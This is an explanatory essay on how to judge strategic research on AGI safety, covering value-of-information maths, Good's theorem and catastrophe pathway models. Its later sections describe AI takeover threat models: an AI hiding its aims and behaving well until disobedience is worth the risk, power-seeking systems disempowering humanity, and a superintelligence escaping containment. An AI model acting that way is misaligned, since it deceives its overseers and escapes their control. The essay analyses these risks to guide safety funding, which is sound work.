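# When strategic research on AGI safety is useful

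## What strategic research on AGI safety is

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers think its arrival could end in catastrophe, and people who want to prevent that have many options, such as training AI systems to behave honestly, finding better ways to confine them, lobbying for a law or negotiating a treaty. Strategic research on AGI safety is the study of which of these to do, in what order, and who should do them. For example, a strategic researcher might ask whether honesty training deserves the next ten million dollars, while an engineer works on the training method itself.

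The field takes most of its vocabulary from risk analysis and decision theory. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines a catastrophe as an event with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and an existential catastrophe as one from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. Definitions of AGI vary more. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) use "AGI" for AI at roughly human level or above in all respects, a stricter test than "most intellectual work". They reserve "superintelligence" for AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

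An intervention is anything an actor can do to change the risk. Barrett and Baum's examples include extra funding for safety research and review boards that could stop dangerous projects, and the actors they consider range from governments and companies to individual AI researchers. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The expected value of an intervention is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by one's credence that it will happen.

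Take a campaign to warn politicians about AGI, with invented numbers. If it goes well, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. If it goes badly, politicians stop taking the subject seriously and the chance rises by 3 points. A funder whose credence in a good result is 0.7 expects a reduction of

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 percentage points,

and should pay for the campaign unless something better is on offer. At a credence of 0.5 the same sum comes to −0.5, and she should keep her money. The break-even point is 0.6. So the campaign looks good or bad depending on a belief about how politicians react, and research might change that belief.

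### Values, strategy and tactics

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies how to reduce existential risk, define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They place it in a hierarchy between values research and tactics research. Values research, which is roughly ethics, is about what we should want, and it produces a goal such as minimising existential risk. Strategy researchers take that goal as given and look for the best plan to achieve it. Tactics researchers work out how to execute the plan, and then people act. Answers near the top of the hierarchy affect more decisions but are less specific about what to do.

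Competition between AI developers is a problem at all three levels. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists an AI race as one of four main sources of risk, along with malicious use, organisational risks and rogue AIs. How worried someone should be about a race depends partly on their values. A person who cares only about people now alive may accept some haste to get earlier cures and greater wealth, while a person who gives equal weight to every future generation will accept much less.

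Suppose that reducing existential risk is the top priority. The strategic questions are then whether to spend effort on easing competition over the alternatives, and what "easing" should mean. In the conference talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked how far ahead of its nearest rival the first successful AI project should be. His best guess was many years, so that the leader could slow down near the end and add safety measures. If he is right, a policy that helps the laggards catch up could do harm even if it made everyone friendlier. Tactical questions come last, once someone has chosen easing competition as a goal. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of how to foster trust and cooperation between the US and Chinese governments on AI development.

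Informing research and improvement research support the work at every level. Informing research finds out what the world is like. Improvement research makes other research better, for instance by borrowing models from economics or computer science. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) is informing research on AI races. It draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 sessions, over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act out possible AI futures. Recurring lessons included that races destabilise the situation, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that corporate and national interests are hard to align. Because the evidence comes from what players did in a simulated world, it probably reveals more about how people reason under competitive pressure than about what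 the US or Chinese government will do. How far the results of such games generalise is a question for improvement research.

The hierarchy simplifies how the research is done. Rozendal and colleagues concede that there is no sharp line between strategy and tactics, and that a single project often belongs to several classes. In a reply to a commenter, Rozendal added that they had drawn the levels as a one-way process for clarity, and that in practice findings at lower levels keep informing the questions at higher ones. Rozendal and colleagues also prefer a broad definition of strategy research, which includes collecting the facts that a strategy needs, to a narrow one that covers only the construction of plans.

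The broad definition seems better, since a measurement can settle which of two plans to choose even if the person who took it proposed neither. But almost any fact about AI, politics or human nature could inform somebody's strategy, so researchers who want funding can always say that their work does. Funders therefore learn very little from the label alone, and need some test of whether a particular study helps.

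### Where the idea came from

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wrote a post on strategic research that listed projects it might include. Two years later Bostrom made the best-known case for such research in the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, summarised his reasoning in *Superintelligence 29*. A discovery usually makes an answer arrive sooner. The timing matters a great deal for questions about AI safety, but hardly at all for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people (or machines) will probably be better equipped to answer anyway. Bostrom therefore favoured time-sensitive work, and he picked out strategic analysis and building a capable community of supporters as two especially good kinds.

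His case for analysis starts from how little anyone knows. Rozendal and colleagues quote him as writing, "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign". A parameter's sign is whether we should want more or less of it. In the 2014 talk, he tried to guess some signs. He thought slower progress in computer hardware would be better, because fast hardware brings AI sooner and lets people build it with less understanding of what they are doing. He found the sign of economic growth very hard to tell and reported that people who had thought hard about it disagreed.

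What Bostrom calls crucial considerations can flip the sign of an action's expected value. These are ideas or arguments that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts, rather than just adjust them. He gives the example of a hiker who is fine-tuning her route and her load of water when she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose, which makes all her careful readings worthless. For a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, he defines a crucial consideration more exactly as one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal.

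Such considerations can come in series, each reversing the last, and Bostrom calls the series a deliberation ladder. His longest technological example concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules:

1. We should fund it, because it could transform medicine, manufacturing and energy.
2. We should not, because terrorists or armies could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
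3. We should after all, because someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people had better get there first.
4. Responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare.
5. Serious preparation will begin only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will run for longer. So we should start at once.
6. Superintelligence, if it came first, could remove the danger from nanotechnology, and nanotechnology would not remove the danger from superintelligence. So we should oppose the funding.
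7. Open opposition would alienate the scientists whose help we need. So we should befriend them and press for safeguards.

Each step is plausible when one reaches it, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that the seventh is the last. A study that finds the next step could be worth more than years of careful work on the wrong subgoal. But whoever finds it has some reason to expect another reversal, so Bostrom advises people to revise their expected values by less than a striking new argument seems to justify, avoid irrevocable actions, and fund more analysis. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he directed, called the search for such steps macrostrategy, and its *Macrostrategy Research Group* investigated which crucial considerations shape what is at stake for humanity's future.

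### A standard in three parts

A workable standard is that strategic research is useful to the extent that it shows which sequences of events and actions are likely, which factors matter most, and which interventions do the most good. A stricter standard would require research to turn up a crucial consideration, as Bostrom's best arguments do, but few studies would meet it, so it would not help a funder choose among ordinary proposals. No single author seems to have stated the broader standard in this form. It combines ideas from several works and has some of their gaps.

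The closest thing to a common source is a list in Barrett and Baum's introduction. They built a diagram of pathways, which are sequences of events and actions that lead to a given outcome, and listed what such a model should help people see: what could happen, where the key uncertainties lie, which earlier events to watch for, and what kinds of intervention could help. Together, the first and third items cover most of the standard's first part.

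The mention of actions draws more on Convergence Analysis' *Four components of strategy research*, which stresses that the order of interventions matters. Its example is a group that could fund doctorates in biosecurity, recruit senior researchers to the subject, or introduce experts to policymakers. Each option has some value alone. Together they may be worth more than the sum of their separate values, but they may be worth much less if the group tries to make introductions before there are any experts to introduce.

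For the second part, Barrett and Baum's "key points of uncertainty" are a start, but a very uncertain factor may make no difference to the risk, while one known almost exactly may drive the whole result. In his talk, Bostrom addresses importance by asking whether more of each basic parameter would make things better or worse. His answers give only the direction of the effect, because he deliberately set aside how strongly anyone could influence the parameter, which a decision-maker also has to know.

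These first two parts are still hard to satisfy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that existing accounts of AI threats name the key actors, capabilities and pathways, but that experts still dispute the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters. It adds that most accounts handle this dispute with narrative or several alternative scenarios, and seldom with explicit probabilities. Ten years earlier, Barrett and Baum did not give numbers for their own parameters, for much the same reason.

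The third part has the clearest origins in earlier work. Barrett and Baum wanted analysts eventually to put numbers into the model so that people could take "the most effective actions". Rozendal and colleagues describe strategic uncertainty as not knowing which actions are valuable, which are insignificant and which are harmful. Identifying the insignificant ones is easy to overlook. A study showing that a popular intervention does nothing doesn't immediately make anyone safer, but it lets the people working on that intervention move to something else. Convergence Analysis also expects the best strategies to be far better than typical ones, which would make ranking them very valuable. It bases this on an analogy with start-ups and the output of researchers, so it is only a reasonable guess.

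Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a study of how to prepare for extremely rapid AI progress, lists several things people could do now, including spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and building AI tools for collective decision-making. A government that can fund only one of these still has to know which would do more good and whether either could backfire.

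Convergence Analysis comes closest to covering the whole three-part standard in one place. It divides strategy research into mapping the options and consequences, constructing strategies, modelling what causes what, and prioritising. But these are tasks for the researcher, while the standard describes what a decision-maker should get at the end, so a team can map and model for years without changing any decision.

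### Interesting, useful and strategically useful

Research can be excellent and still fail this standard. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics and earned him a Fields Medal. But it made no pathway to an AGI catastrophe look more or less likely, and it gave no government or laboratory a reason to prefer one intervention to another. It is also clearly the kind of timeless work that Bostrom would postpone. He quotes a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal shows that the winner could have accomplished something important, and that he didn't. The remark seems right as a judgement about strategic use, though it is unfair to mathematics as a human achievement.

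Whether a finding is strategically useful depends on what else the reader knows, as well as on its subject matter. Rozendal and colleagues ask the reader to imagine learning of an improved method of gene writing. Someone with no picture of how biological catastrophes might unfold would not know what to do with the news, while someone with such a picture could ask which parameters the method changes, what might follow and how best to respond.

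Direct technical progress is another separate merit. An engineer who invents a better way to confine a powerful AI system may lower the risk for everyone who adopts it, even if nobody's priorities change. The strategic question is whether the intervention that produced her work was a good one to support. Barrett and Baum warn that anyone who encourages safety research has to know whether a given activity would raise or lower the risk. The same work can have both technical and strategic merit. Barrett and Baum identify a key uncertainty about which combination of measures would make a superintelligence's goals safe. An experiment showing that one measure was enough by itself would be a technical advance, and funders could also use it to decide which of the other measures to stop paying for.

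## When reducing uncertainty improves a decision

A funder can estimate the value of an experiment before anyone runs it. She compares how well she expects to do if she chooses now with how well she expects to do if she sees the result first. The difference is the value of the information, measured in the units she uses for the decision, such as dollars, lives or percentage points of risk.

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) developed techniques of this kind for business problems, and decision analysts still use two of its quantities. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the value of learning the exact answer to a question. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a real study, whose answer may be wrong.

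Write a for an option, θ for the true state of the world, and U(a, θ) for how good the option is in that state. E[ ] stands for expected value. Then

EVPI = E[ max over a of U(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ U(a, θ) ].

In the first term, she learns the true state and then picks the best option for it, while in the second she has to pick one option for all the states. Both terms use her current credences because she doesn't yet know what she will learn.

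A real study gives her a result x that bears on θ without settling it. The bar in the next formula means "given":

EVSI = E[ max over a of E[ U(a, θ) | x ] ] − max over a of E[ U(a, θ) ].

Here she picks the best option for each possible result, and the outer E[ ] averages over those results.

In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard, an engineer at Stanford, imagined paying a clairvoyant to resolve an uncertainty. The most one should pay is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). It caps what any experiment on the same question is worth, since no experiment can provide more than certainty. Howard compared this limit to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine against which engineers judge real ones. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applies the idea to global catastrophic risks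 such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war, using a formula that measures risk reduction per unit of cost. He adds that EVPI alone cannot predict how valuable a specific piece of research will be.

### A choice between two programmes

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two programmes, A or B, and the better choice depends on whether AI progress is abrupt or gradual. A might be a plan for shutting down dangerous systems in an emergency, and B a slow effort to train regulators. She thinks there is a 40% chance that progress will be abrupt. The table shows how much each programme would reduce the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

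| | Abrupt (credence 0.4) | Gradual (credence 0.6) | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Programme B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Better programme in each case | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.76 |

Without more information, she should fund A, which gains an expected 0.52 points. With perfect information, she would fund A in the abrupt case and B in the gradual case, which gains an expected 0.76. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference, 0.24 points.

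The whole gain comes from the gradual case. She was going to fund A anyway, so learning that progress will be abrupt wouldn't change her decision. If she learns that it will be gradual, she can switch to B and gain 0.4 points. The probability of that is 0.6, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 points.

Now suppose that a research team can study the question and will report the right answer with probability q, whichever answer is right. (Take q to be at least 0.5, since she could simply reverse the conclusions of a team that was usually wrong.) If the team reports abrupt progress, she stays with A. If it reports gradual progress she can switch to B. The switch pays off when the report is right, which has probability 0.6q, and she gains 0.4 points. It backfires when progress is really abrupt and the team has made a mistake, which has probability 0.4(1 − q). Then she gives up A's 1.0 for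 B's 0.1 and loses 0.9 points. Her expected gain from following the report is

0.6q × 0.4 − 0.4(1 − q) × 0.9 = 0.6q − 0.36.

At q = 1 this equals the EVPI of 0.24. At q = 0.8 it is 0.12, so a team that is right four times out of five delivers only half the value of a perfect one. At q = 0.6 it is zero. Below that, following the report would be worse than ignoring it, so the funder funds A whatever the team finds and the EVSI stays at zero.

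The cut-off of 0.6 can be derived with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence. The two programmes are equally good when her credence in abrupt progress is 4/13, or about 0.31, and she prefers A when it is higher. If q = 0.6, a report of gradual progress lowers her credence from 0.4 to exactly 4/13. If q is lower, her credence stays above 4/13 after the same report, so she still prefers A.

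Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Wrongly reporting gradual progress can lose her 0.9 points, while wrongly reporting abrupt progress only makes her miss a gain of 0.4. A cautious team that reports gradual progress only when it is certain might catch half of the gradual cases and never mislabel an abrupt one. It would be right 70% of the time, and its study would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 points. A second team might recognise every gradual case but mislabel half of the abrupt ones. It would be right 80% of the time, but its study would be worth only 0.24 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.06 points. A funder who chose between the teams on overall accuracy would pick the less useful study.

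These figures leave out the price of the study. To decide whether to commission it, she has to subtract what the same money would have achieved elsewhere and anything she loses by waiting. If the budget for the q = 0.8 study could buy 0.15 points of risk reduction directly, she should skip the study.

### Why less uncertainty is not enough

The worthless study would still reduce the funder's uncertainty, even though it wouldn't change which programme she funds. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A funder with a credence of 0.4 in abrupt progress has 0.97 bits of uncertainty. A study with q = 0.6 would reduce that by about 0.03 bits on average.

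A study with q = 0.8 would remove 0.27 bits, a little over a quarter of the funder's uncertainty, and provide half of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). So the improvement in a decision isn't proportional to the number of bits removed, even for a single question and a single funder.

Howard criticized attempts to use Claude Shannon's theory of information outside communications engineering. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so if losing all your assets in the stock market is as likely as having whale steak for supper, learning of either event gives you the same amount of information. Howard argued that no theory that ignores consequences could describe how much uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

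His example is a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know its cost of doing the work, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It also doesn't know its competitors' lowest bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If it bids below that, it wins the contract and earns its bid minus the cost. Otherwise it gets nothing. Its best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96.

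Howard then asked what the clairvoyant's answers would be worth:

- Knowing the cost would raise the expected profit to 28/96, so it is worth 1/96.
- Knowing the lowest competing bid would raise it to 54/96, so it is worth 27/96.
- Knowing both would raise it to 56/96, so the pair is worth 29/96.

The competing bid has only twice the range of the cost, but learning it is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost. Howard explains that the company can do more with it. Knowing the competing bid lets the company win the contract whenever it wants to, by bidding just below, whereas knowing the cost only helps it avoid contracts that would lose money.

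Answering two research questions together can be worth much more than the sum of answering each alone, so a funder who evaluates questions one at a time may reject two that deserve funding together. Suppose she can choose a safe project that reduces risk by 0.55 points, or a treaty project that reduces it by 1.0 points if two independent conditions both hold and does nothing otherwise. Each condition has a probability of one half. Learning that one condition holds raises the treaty project's expected value only from 0.25 to 0.5, so she would still choose the safe project, and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) about either condition alone is zero. If she could learn both answers, there is a one in four chance that she would switch to the treaty project and gain 0.45 points, so answering both questions is worth about 0.11 points.

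The first condition for a study to improve a decision is that the choice is still open. If the funder has already signed a ten-year contract for A, the EVPI of every question about A and B is zero for her, though it may be positive for someone else.

At least one possible result of the study must also change what she does. The q = 0.6 study doesn't meet this condition, and no study can, however accurate, when one option is better in every state. If B reduced risk by only 0.1 points in the gradual case, A would be better in both columns, and she would have no reason to resolve her uncertainty about AI progress, even if it were complete.

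Finally, the options must differ enough for a change of decision to matter. If B's effect in the gradual case were 0.21 points, perfect information would have a 60% chance of changing her decision, but switching would gain her only 0.01 points, so the EVPI would be 0.006 points.

The EA Forum's *Value of information* combines the last two conditions in one definition, in which the value depends on how likely the information is to change the decision and how much of an improvement the change would be. It adds that information is usually worth more when the relevant credences are less resilient, meaning that new evidence would move them further. Suppose two funders both have a credence of 0.4 in abrupt progress, one after reading thirty careful studies and the other on a hunch. A thirty-first study with the same methods would mostly repeat what the first funder knows, so it probably wouldn't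 move her to 0.31, but it could easily move the second funder that far. Estimating the value of more research therefore requires knowing both a funder's current credence and how much the available evidence would change it.

### Good's theorem and its assumptions

The EVSI in the example was never below zero, and this holds more generally. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of an ideal agent's decision.

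Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. He has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given everything you know about the race. If a probability is just a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both probabilities are correct. The puzzle is why you should base your bet on the second.

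Good's reply was that you will expect to do better. His proof needs only one observation. Break the expected value of each option into the parts that come from each possible result of the study. With q = 0.8, the two programmes divide up like this:

| | Team reports abrupt | Team reports gradual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 0.344 | 0.176 | 0.52 |
| Programme B | 0.104 | 0.296 | 0.40 |
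| Better programme in each column | 0.344 | 0.296 | 0.64 |

Someone who chooses now has to take a whole row. Someone who waits for the report can take the best entry in each column. She can't do worse that way, because she could always take the same row every time. In symbols, if f(j, k) is the part of option j's expected value that comes from result k, then

sum over k of [ max over j of f(j, k) ] ≥ max over j of [ sum over k of f(j, k) ].

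The two sides are equal only when one option is at least as good as the others whatever the result. The theorem therefore shows that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation, and that it improves the decision only if some result would change the choice, which is the second condition for a useful study.

Torsell points out that the idea is older than Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s but never published it, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published two related arguments in 1931. She first showed that a gambler who makes a series of bets will actually win at least as much with more evidence, if her probabilities match the real frequencies. She then dropped that condition and showed only that the gambler's expected gains are at least as large. Strategic research on AGI has to rely on the second kind of argument, because we can't repeat the arrival of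 AGI many times and average the results.

A study that improves the expected outcome can still make the actual outcome worse. At q = 0.8, there is an 8% chance that the team wrongly reports gradual progress and the funder loses 0.9 points as a result. In that case, she would have done better without the study. Even perfect information can lead to a worse outcome when it settles only one of several uncertainties. In Howard's bidding problem, a company that learns its cost will be zero lowers its bid from 5/4 to 1. If the lowest competing bid turns out to be 1.5, the company earns 1 instead of the 5/4 it would have earned without this information.

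The assumptions of Good's theorem matter more for practice. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" as usually stated and examines what the proof presupposes. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, accepts the proof but lists its assumptions.

The evidence has to be free, and gathering it must not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the second requirement with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry. Similarly, a study that predicts abrupt AI progress could raise the risk by making developers hurry. If it raises the risk by 0.15 points, a study with an EVSI of 0.12 does more harm than good, even if it costs nothing. A related problem arises when other people can see what the funder has learned and respond to it. Game theorists know of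 cases where a player does better with less information.

The agent must also be sure that she will revise her credences by Bayes' theorem and then choose the best option. Skyrms's counterexample is a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. Ordinary overconfidence can also make free evidence harmful. An ideal funder would read a study with q = 0.55 and ignore it. A funder who treats every report as certain will switch to B whenever the team reports gradual progress, which changes her expected result by 0.6 × 0.55 − 0.36 = −0.03 points. If she knows this about herself, she should decline to read the study even though it is free.

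Finally, Good's theorem assumes Leonard Savage's decision theory, which treats the state of the world as separate from the agent's choice. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent values an act by how good the news would be that she had performed it. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. She now offers you a free look inside the opaque box. If you looked, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque one is empty. An evidential decision theorist would therefore decline to look, even though the information is free. Most funding decisions don't have this structure, because the pace of AI progress doesn't depend on a prediction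 of which programme one funder would choose.

Good's result also holds without some of his other assumptions. He assumed that the agent becomes certain of some statement, which almost never happens to someone reading a report about AI. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended the result to evidence that only makes a statement more or less probable. Skyrms dropped nearly every assumption about what prompts the change of mind, so the result also covers an agent who makes no new observation and only thinks.

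That generality is useful here because much strategic research, such as Bostrom's work on deliberation ladders, consists of thinking about facts that everyone already has. Skyrms still requires the agent to trust her future opinion. If she supposes that her credence in abrupt progress will be 0.7 after a month of reflection, then under that supposition her credence today should also be 0.7. Someone who expects a month with a persuasive lobbyist to push her to 0.7 whatever the truth is does not meet this requirement, so the theorem gives her no reason to spend the month with the lobbyist.

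### When a result widens uncertainty

Some of the most useful research results increase uncertainty, although people often describe the purpose of research as reducing it. Suppose a second funder is choosing between the same two programmes but is fairly confident that progress will be gradual, with a credence of only 0.2 in abrupt progress. For her, B is worth 0.5 points and A is worth 0.36, so she plans to fund B. The team with q = 0.8 offers her its study.

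If the team reports gradual progress, which she gives a probability of 0.68, her credence in abrupt progress falls to about 0.06. She is then almost certain that progress will be gradual, and she funds B as she already planned. If the team reports abrupt progress, her credence in it rises to 0.5. Her uncertainty increases from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two possible answers. At that credence, A is worth 0.6 points and B only 0.35, so she switches to A and expects to gain 0.25 points. The study's EVSI is therefore 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08 points, all of which comes from the result that makes her more uncertain.

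This is consistent with information theory. A single result can raise the funder's uncertainty, but if she updates by Bayes' theorem, her uncertainty can never rise on average. Here it falls by an average of 0.18 bits across the two results. If she paid researchers according to how much they reduced her uncertainty, she would reward the report that didn't change her decision and penalise the one that led her to move her money.

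Her new choice is better by the evidence she now has, even though she is less sure what will happen. B looked safe only because she had been too confident that progress would be gradual. The switch can still turn out badly, since she gets 0.2 points instead of 0.6 if progress is gradual. But that result wouldn't mean she chose badly, because she had no way of knowing it when she chose.

A harder version of this case arises when the result introduces a possibility the funder had never considered. For example, a study might find that progress could stall for a decade and then resume abruptly, and that neither programme would survive the wait. Her uncertainty would grow because she would have more states to consider, and she may well make a better decision as a result. Yet she could not have calculated the EVSI of that study in advance, since she had no credence in a state she hadn't thought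 of. Skyrms's generalisation allows for unexpected kinds of evidence, but it still starts from a fixed set of states and options.

A student of operations research similarly says, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Value of Information*, that decision analysis usually assumes a "small world", in which the model is complete and unbiased. Someone choosing a career, however, may find it harder to list the options than to pick one. The commenter thinks value of information is still a useful concept there, though mostly for deciding when to stop gathering information.

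Early strategic research on AGI looks more like the career choice than like Howard's auction, so its most valuable results may be the ones the formulas handle worst. A funder who suspects that her table is missing a row or a column can set aside some credence for it. But she has to guess the numbers that go there, and the EVSI she calculates will be no more reliable than those guesses.

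## Working out which sequences of events are likely

The funder in the last section simply had a credence of 0.4 in abrupt AI progress. To reach or improve on a number like that, someone has to work out how the arrival of AGI could unfold.

A sequence of events is a list of things that happen. For example, a company trains a powerful AI system, the system copies itself to computers outside the company, and nobody manages to shut it down. A sequence of choices lists who decides what, and what they know at the time. For example, the company might choose whether to release the system, and after an accident a government might choose whether to step in.

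A strategist who looks only at events can miss the choices she could influence. Suppose an AI accident has a 30% chance of growing into a catastrophe. That figure could be the average of a 10% risk if governments respond firmly and a 50% risk if they don't, with each equally likely. A campaigner who could guarantee a firm response would cut the risk from 30% to 10%, but she can't see this from the average. Looking only at choices is also inadequate, because she can't learn from a list of possible government responses whether the accident is likely or whether any response would come in time.

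AI systems may make choices too. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI system with long-term aims of its own might behave well for years after its release because disobedience wasn't yet worth the risk of getting caught. Three years without an incident are therefore much weaker evidence that such a system is safe than that a valve works.

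### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works backwards. The analyst writes the events and conditions that could cause the outcome underneath it, then the possible causes of each of those, and joins them with logic gates. An AND gate requires everything directly below it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one thing. Engineers have long used fault trees on nuclear power plants, notably in the US reactor safety study of 1975. An influence diagram runs forwards, with arrows from each factor to whatever it affects. Some factors are decisions and the rest are chance events.

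Barrett and Baum combined the two in ASI-PATH, the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model. It covers one kind of catastrophe. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software, the improvements build on each other until the AI is superintelligent (the "takeoff"), and it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold:

1. Superintelligence is possible by this route.
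2. Someone creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

Blocking any one of the six conditions would prevent this kind of catastrophe, but people can't influence all of them. Nobody can choose whether the first condition holds, and Bostrom argued that an AI with such an advantage would be impossible to deter. The model's five interventions all act on the second, third and fourth conditions. Review boards can stop a seed AI project or require it to use containment. Enhanced humans might keep up with a slow takeoff. Confinement could stop a superintelligence from escaping, and so could other AI systems acting as police. Encouraging safety research makes it more likely that someone gives the AI the right goals.

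Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from an intervention to each thing it affects, because the effects may differ. They suggest that review boards may work well against a large project to imitate parts of the brain, but badly against an AI that emerges from existing networks. They draw 30 arrows from encouraging safety research, one for each combination of three approaches to safe goals, five ways to fail, and two periods (before and during takeoff). It may be easy to persuade developers to attempt a safety proof before launch, but hopeless to repair a flawed theory once takeoff has begun.

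The most original feature is a gate marked "AND/OR?", which Barrett and Baum use where they don't know whether any one input is enough or all are necessary. One such gate joins four safety measures that developers could build in before takeoff: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI changes itself, openness to correction, and anything else that might help.

Suppose each of the four measures has an independent 50% chance of failing. Developers fail about 6% of the time if one success is enough, but about 94% of the time if they need all four. In that case, a funder can't drop the other measures once one works. Perfecting the first measure raises the chance of success only from 6% to 12.5%, while perfecting the last, after the other three, raises it from 50% to 100%. She should therefore plan to pay for all four or put her money elsewhere. Barrett and Baum propose giving each version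 of the logic a probability, as an analyst would for an uncertain number.

Without numbers, every box in ASI-PATH is true or false, so the model shows how a catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is.

Some of its assumptions also look dated. AI that improves AI gets more attention now than it did in 2016, but the idea of a single seed AI with a launch date now seems unrealistic. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks how much AI already speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median guess is a factor of two. In this picture, people and AI systems improve AI together, and the human share shrinks gradually. That makes it harder to separate "before takeoff" from "during takeoff", the distinction ASI-PATH uses to sort every failure of goal safety.

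The model also has a main branch for whole brain emulation (scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer) and includes mathematical proof as one of two main approaches to safe goals. Today's developers mostly select systems that perform well on measured behaviour. Carlsmith notes that they don't directly control or understand the resulting objectives, so there is little about those objectives that anyone could prove. An analyst could replace these branches and still use the same method.

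### Putting numbers on the stages

Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote down an argument for catastrophe by 2070 and estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and accurately model how gaining power over people would help them.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
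|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
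| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is roughly 5%. His 40% for the third premise reflects reasons on both sides. He expects a system that would never seek power under any circumstances to be very hard to build, but developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, and ordinary testing might catch most of the systems that do. For the fifth premise, he stresses that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less than the loss of human control everywhere.

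He asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%. The revised report keeps the original six credences, so a reader can't tell which premises he changed his mind about. A strategist would most like to know this, because she might favour whatever can be ready quickly if APS systems are coming sooner, but research on making them safe, or a ban, if that is harder than he had thought.

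Carlsmith follows only one route to catastrophe, whereas a probability tree also includes the alternatives. Luke Muehlhauser drew a simple tree in 2012 that split first on which transformative event would come first. For illustration, he gave 1% to an AI with safe goals, 52% to an AI with unsafe goals, 7% to whole brain emulation, 35% to some other doom and 5% to anything else.

Muehlhauser then added a choice to the tree about whether a private group that cares about safety makes a "push" by spending at least $30 billion on brain emulation within 30 years. With that money, the group might succeed before any government, and the researchers it uploaded might then work out how to build a safe AI. Comparing the tree with and without the push gives an estimate of what the money achieves, which helps in deciding whether to spend it. Such a tree is easy to get wrong. One reader noticed that the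 probabilities after "push" and the probabilities after "no push" should each add up to 1, but in Muehlhauser's drawing they didn't.

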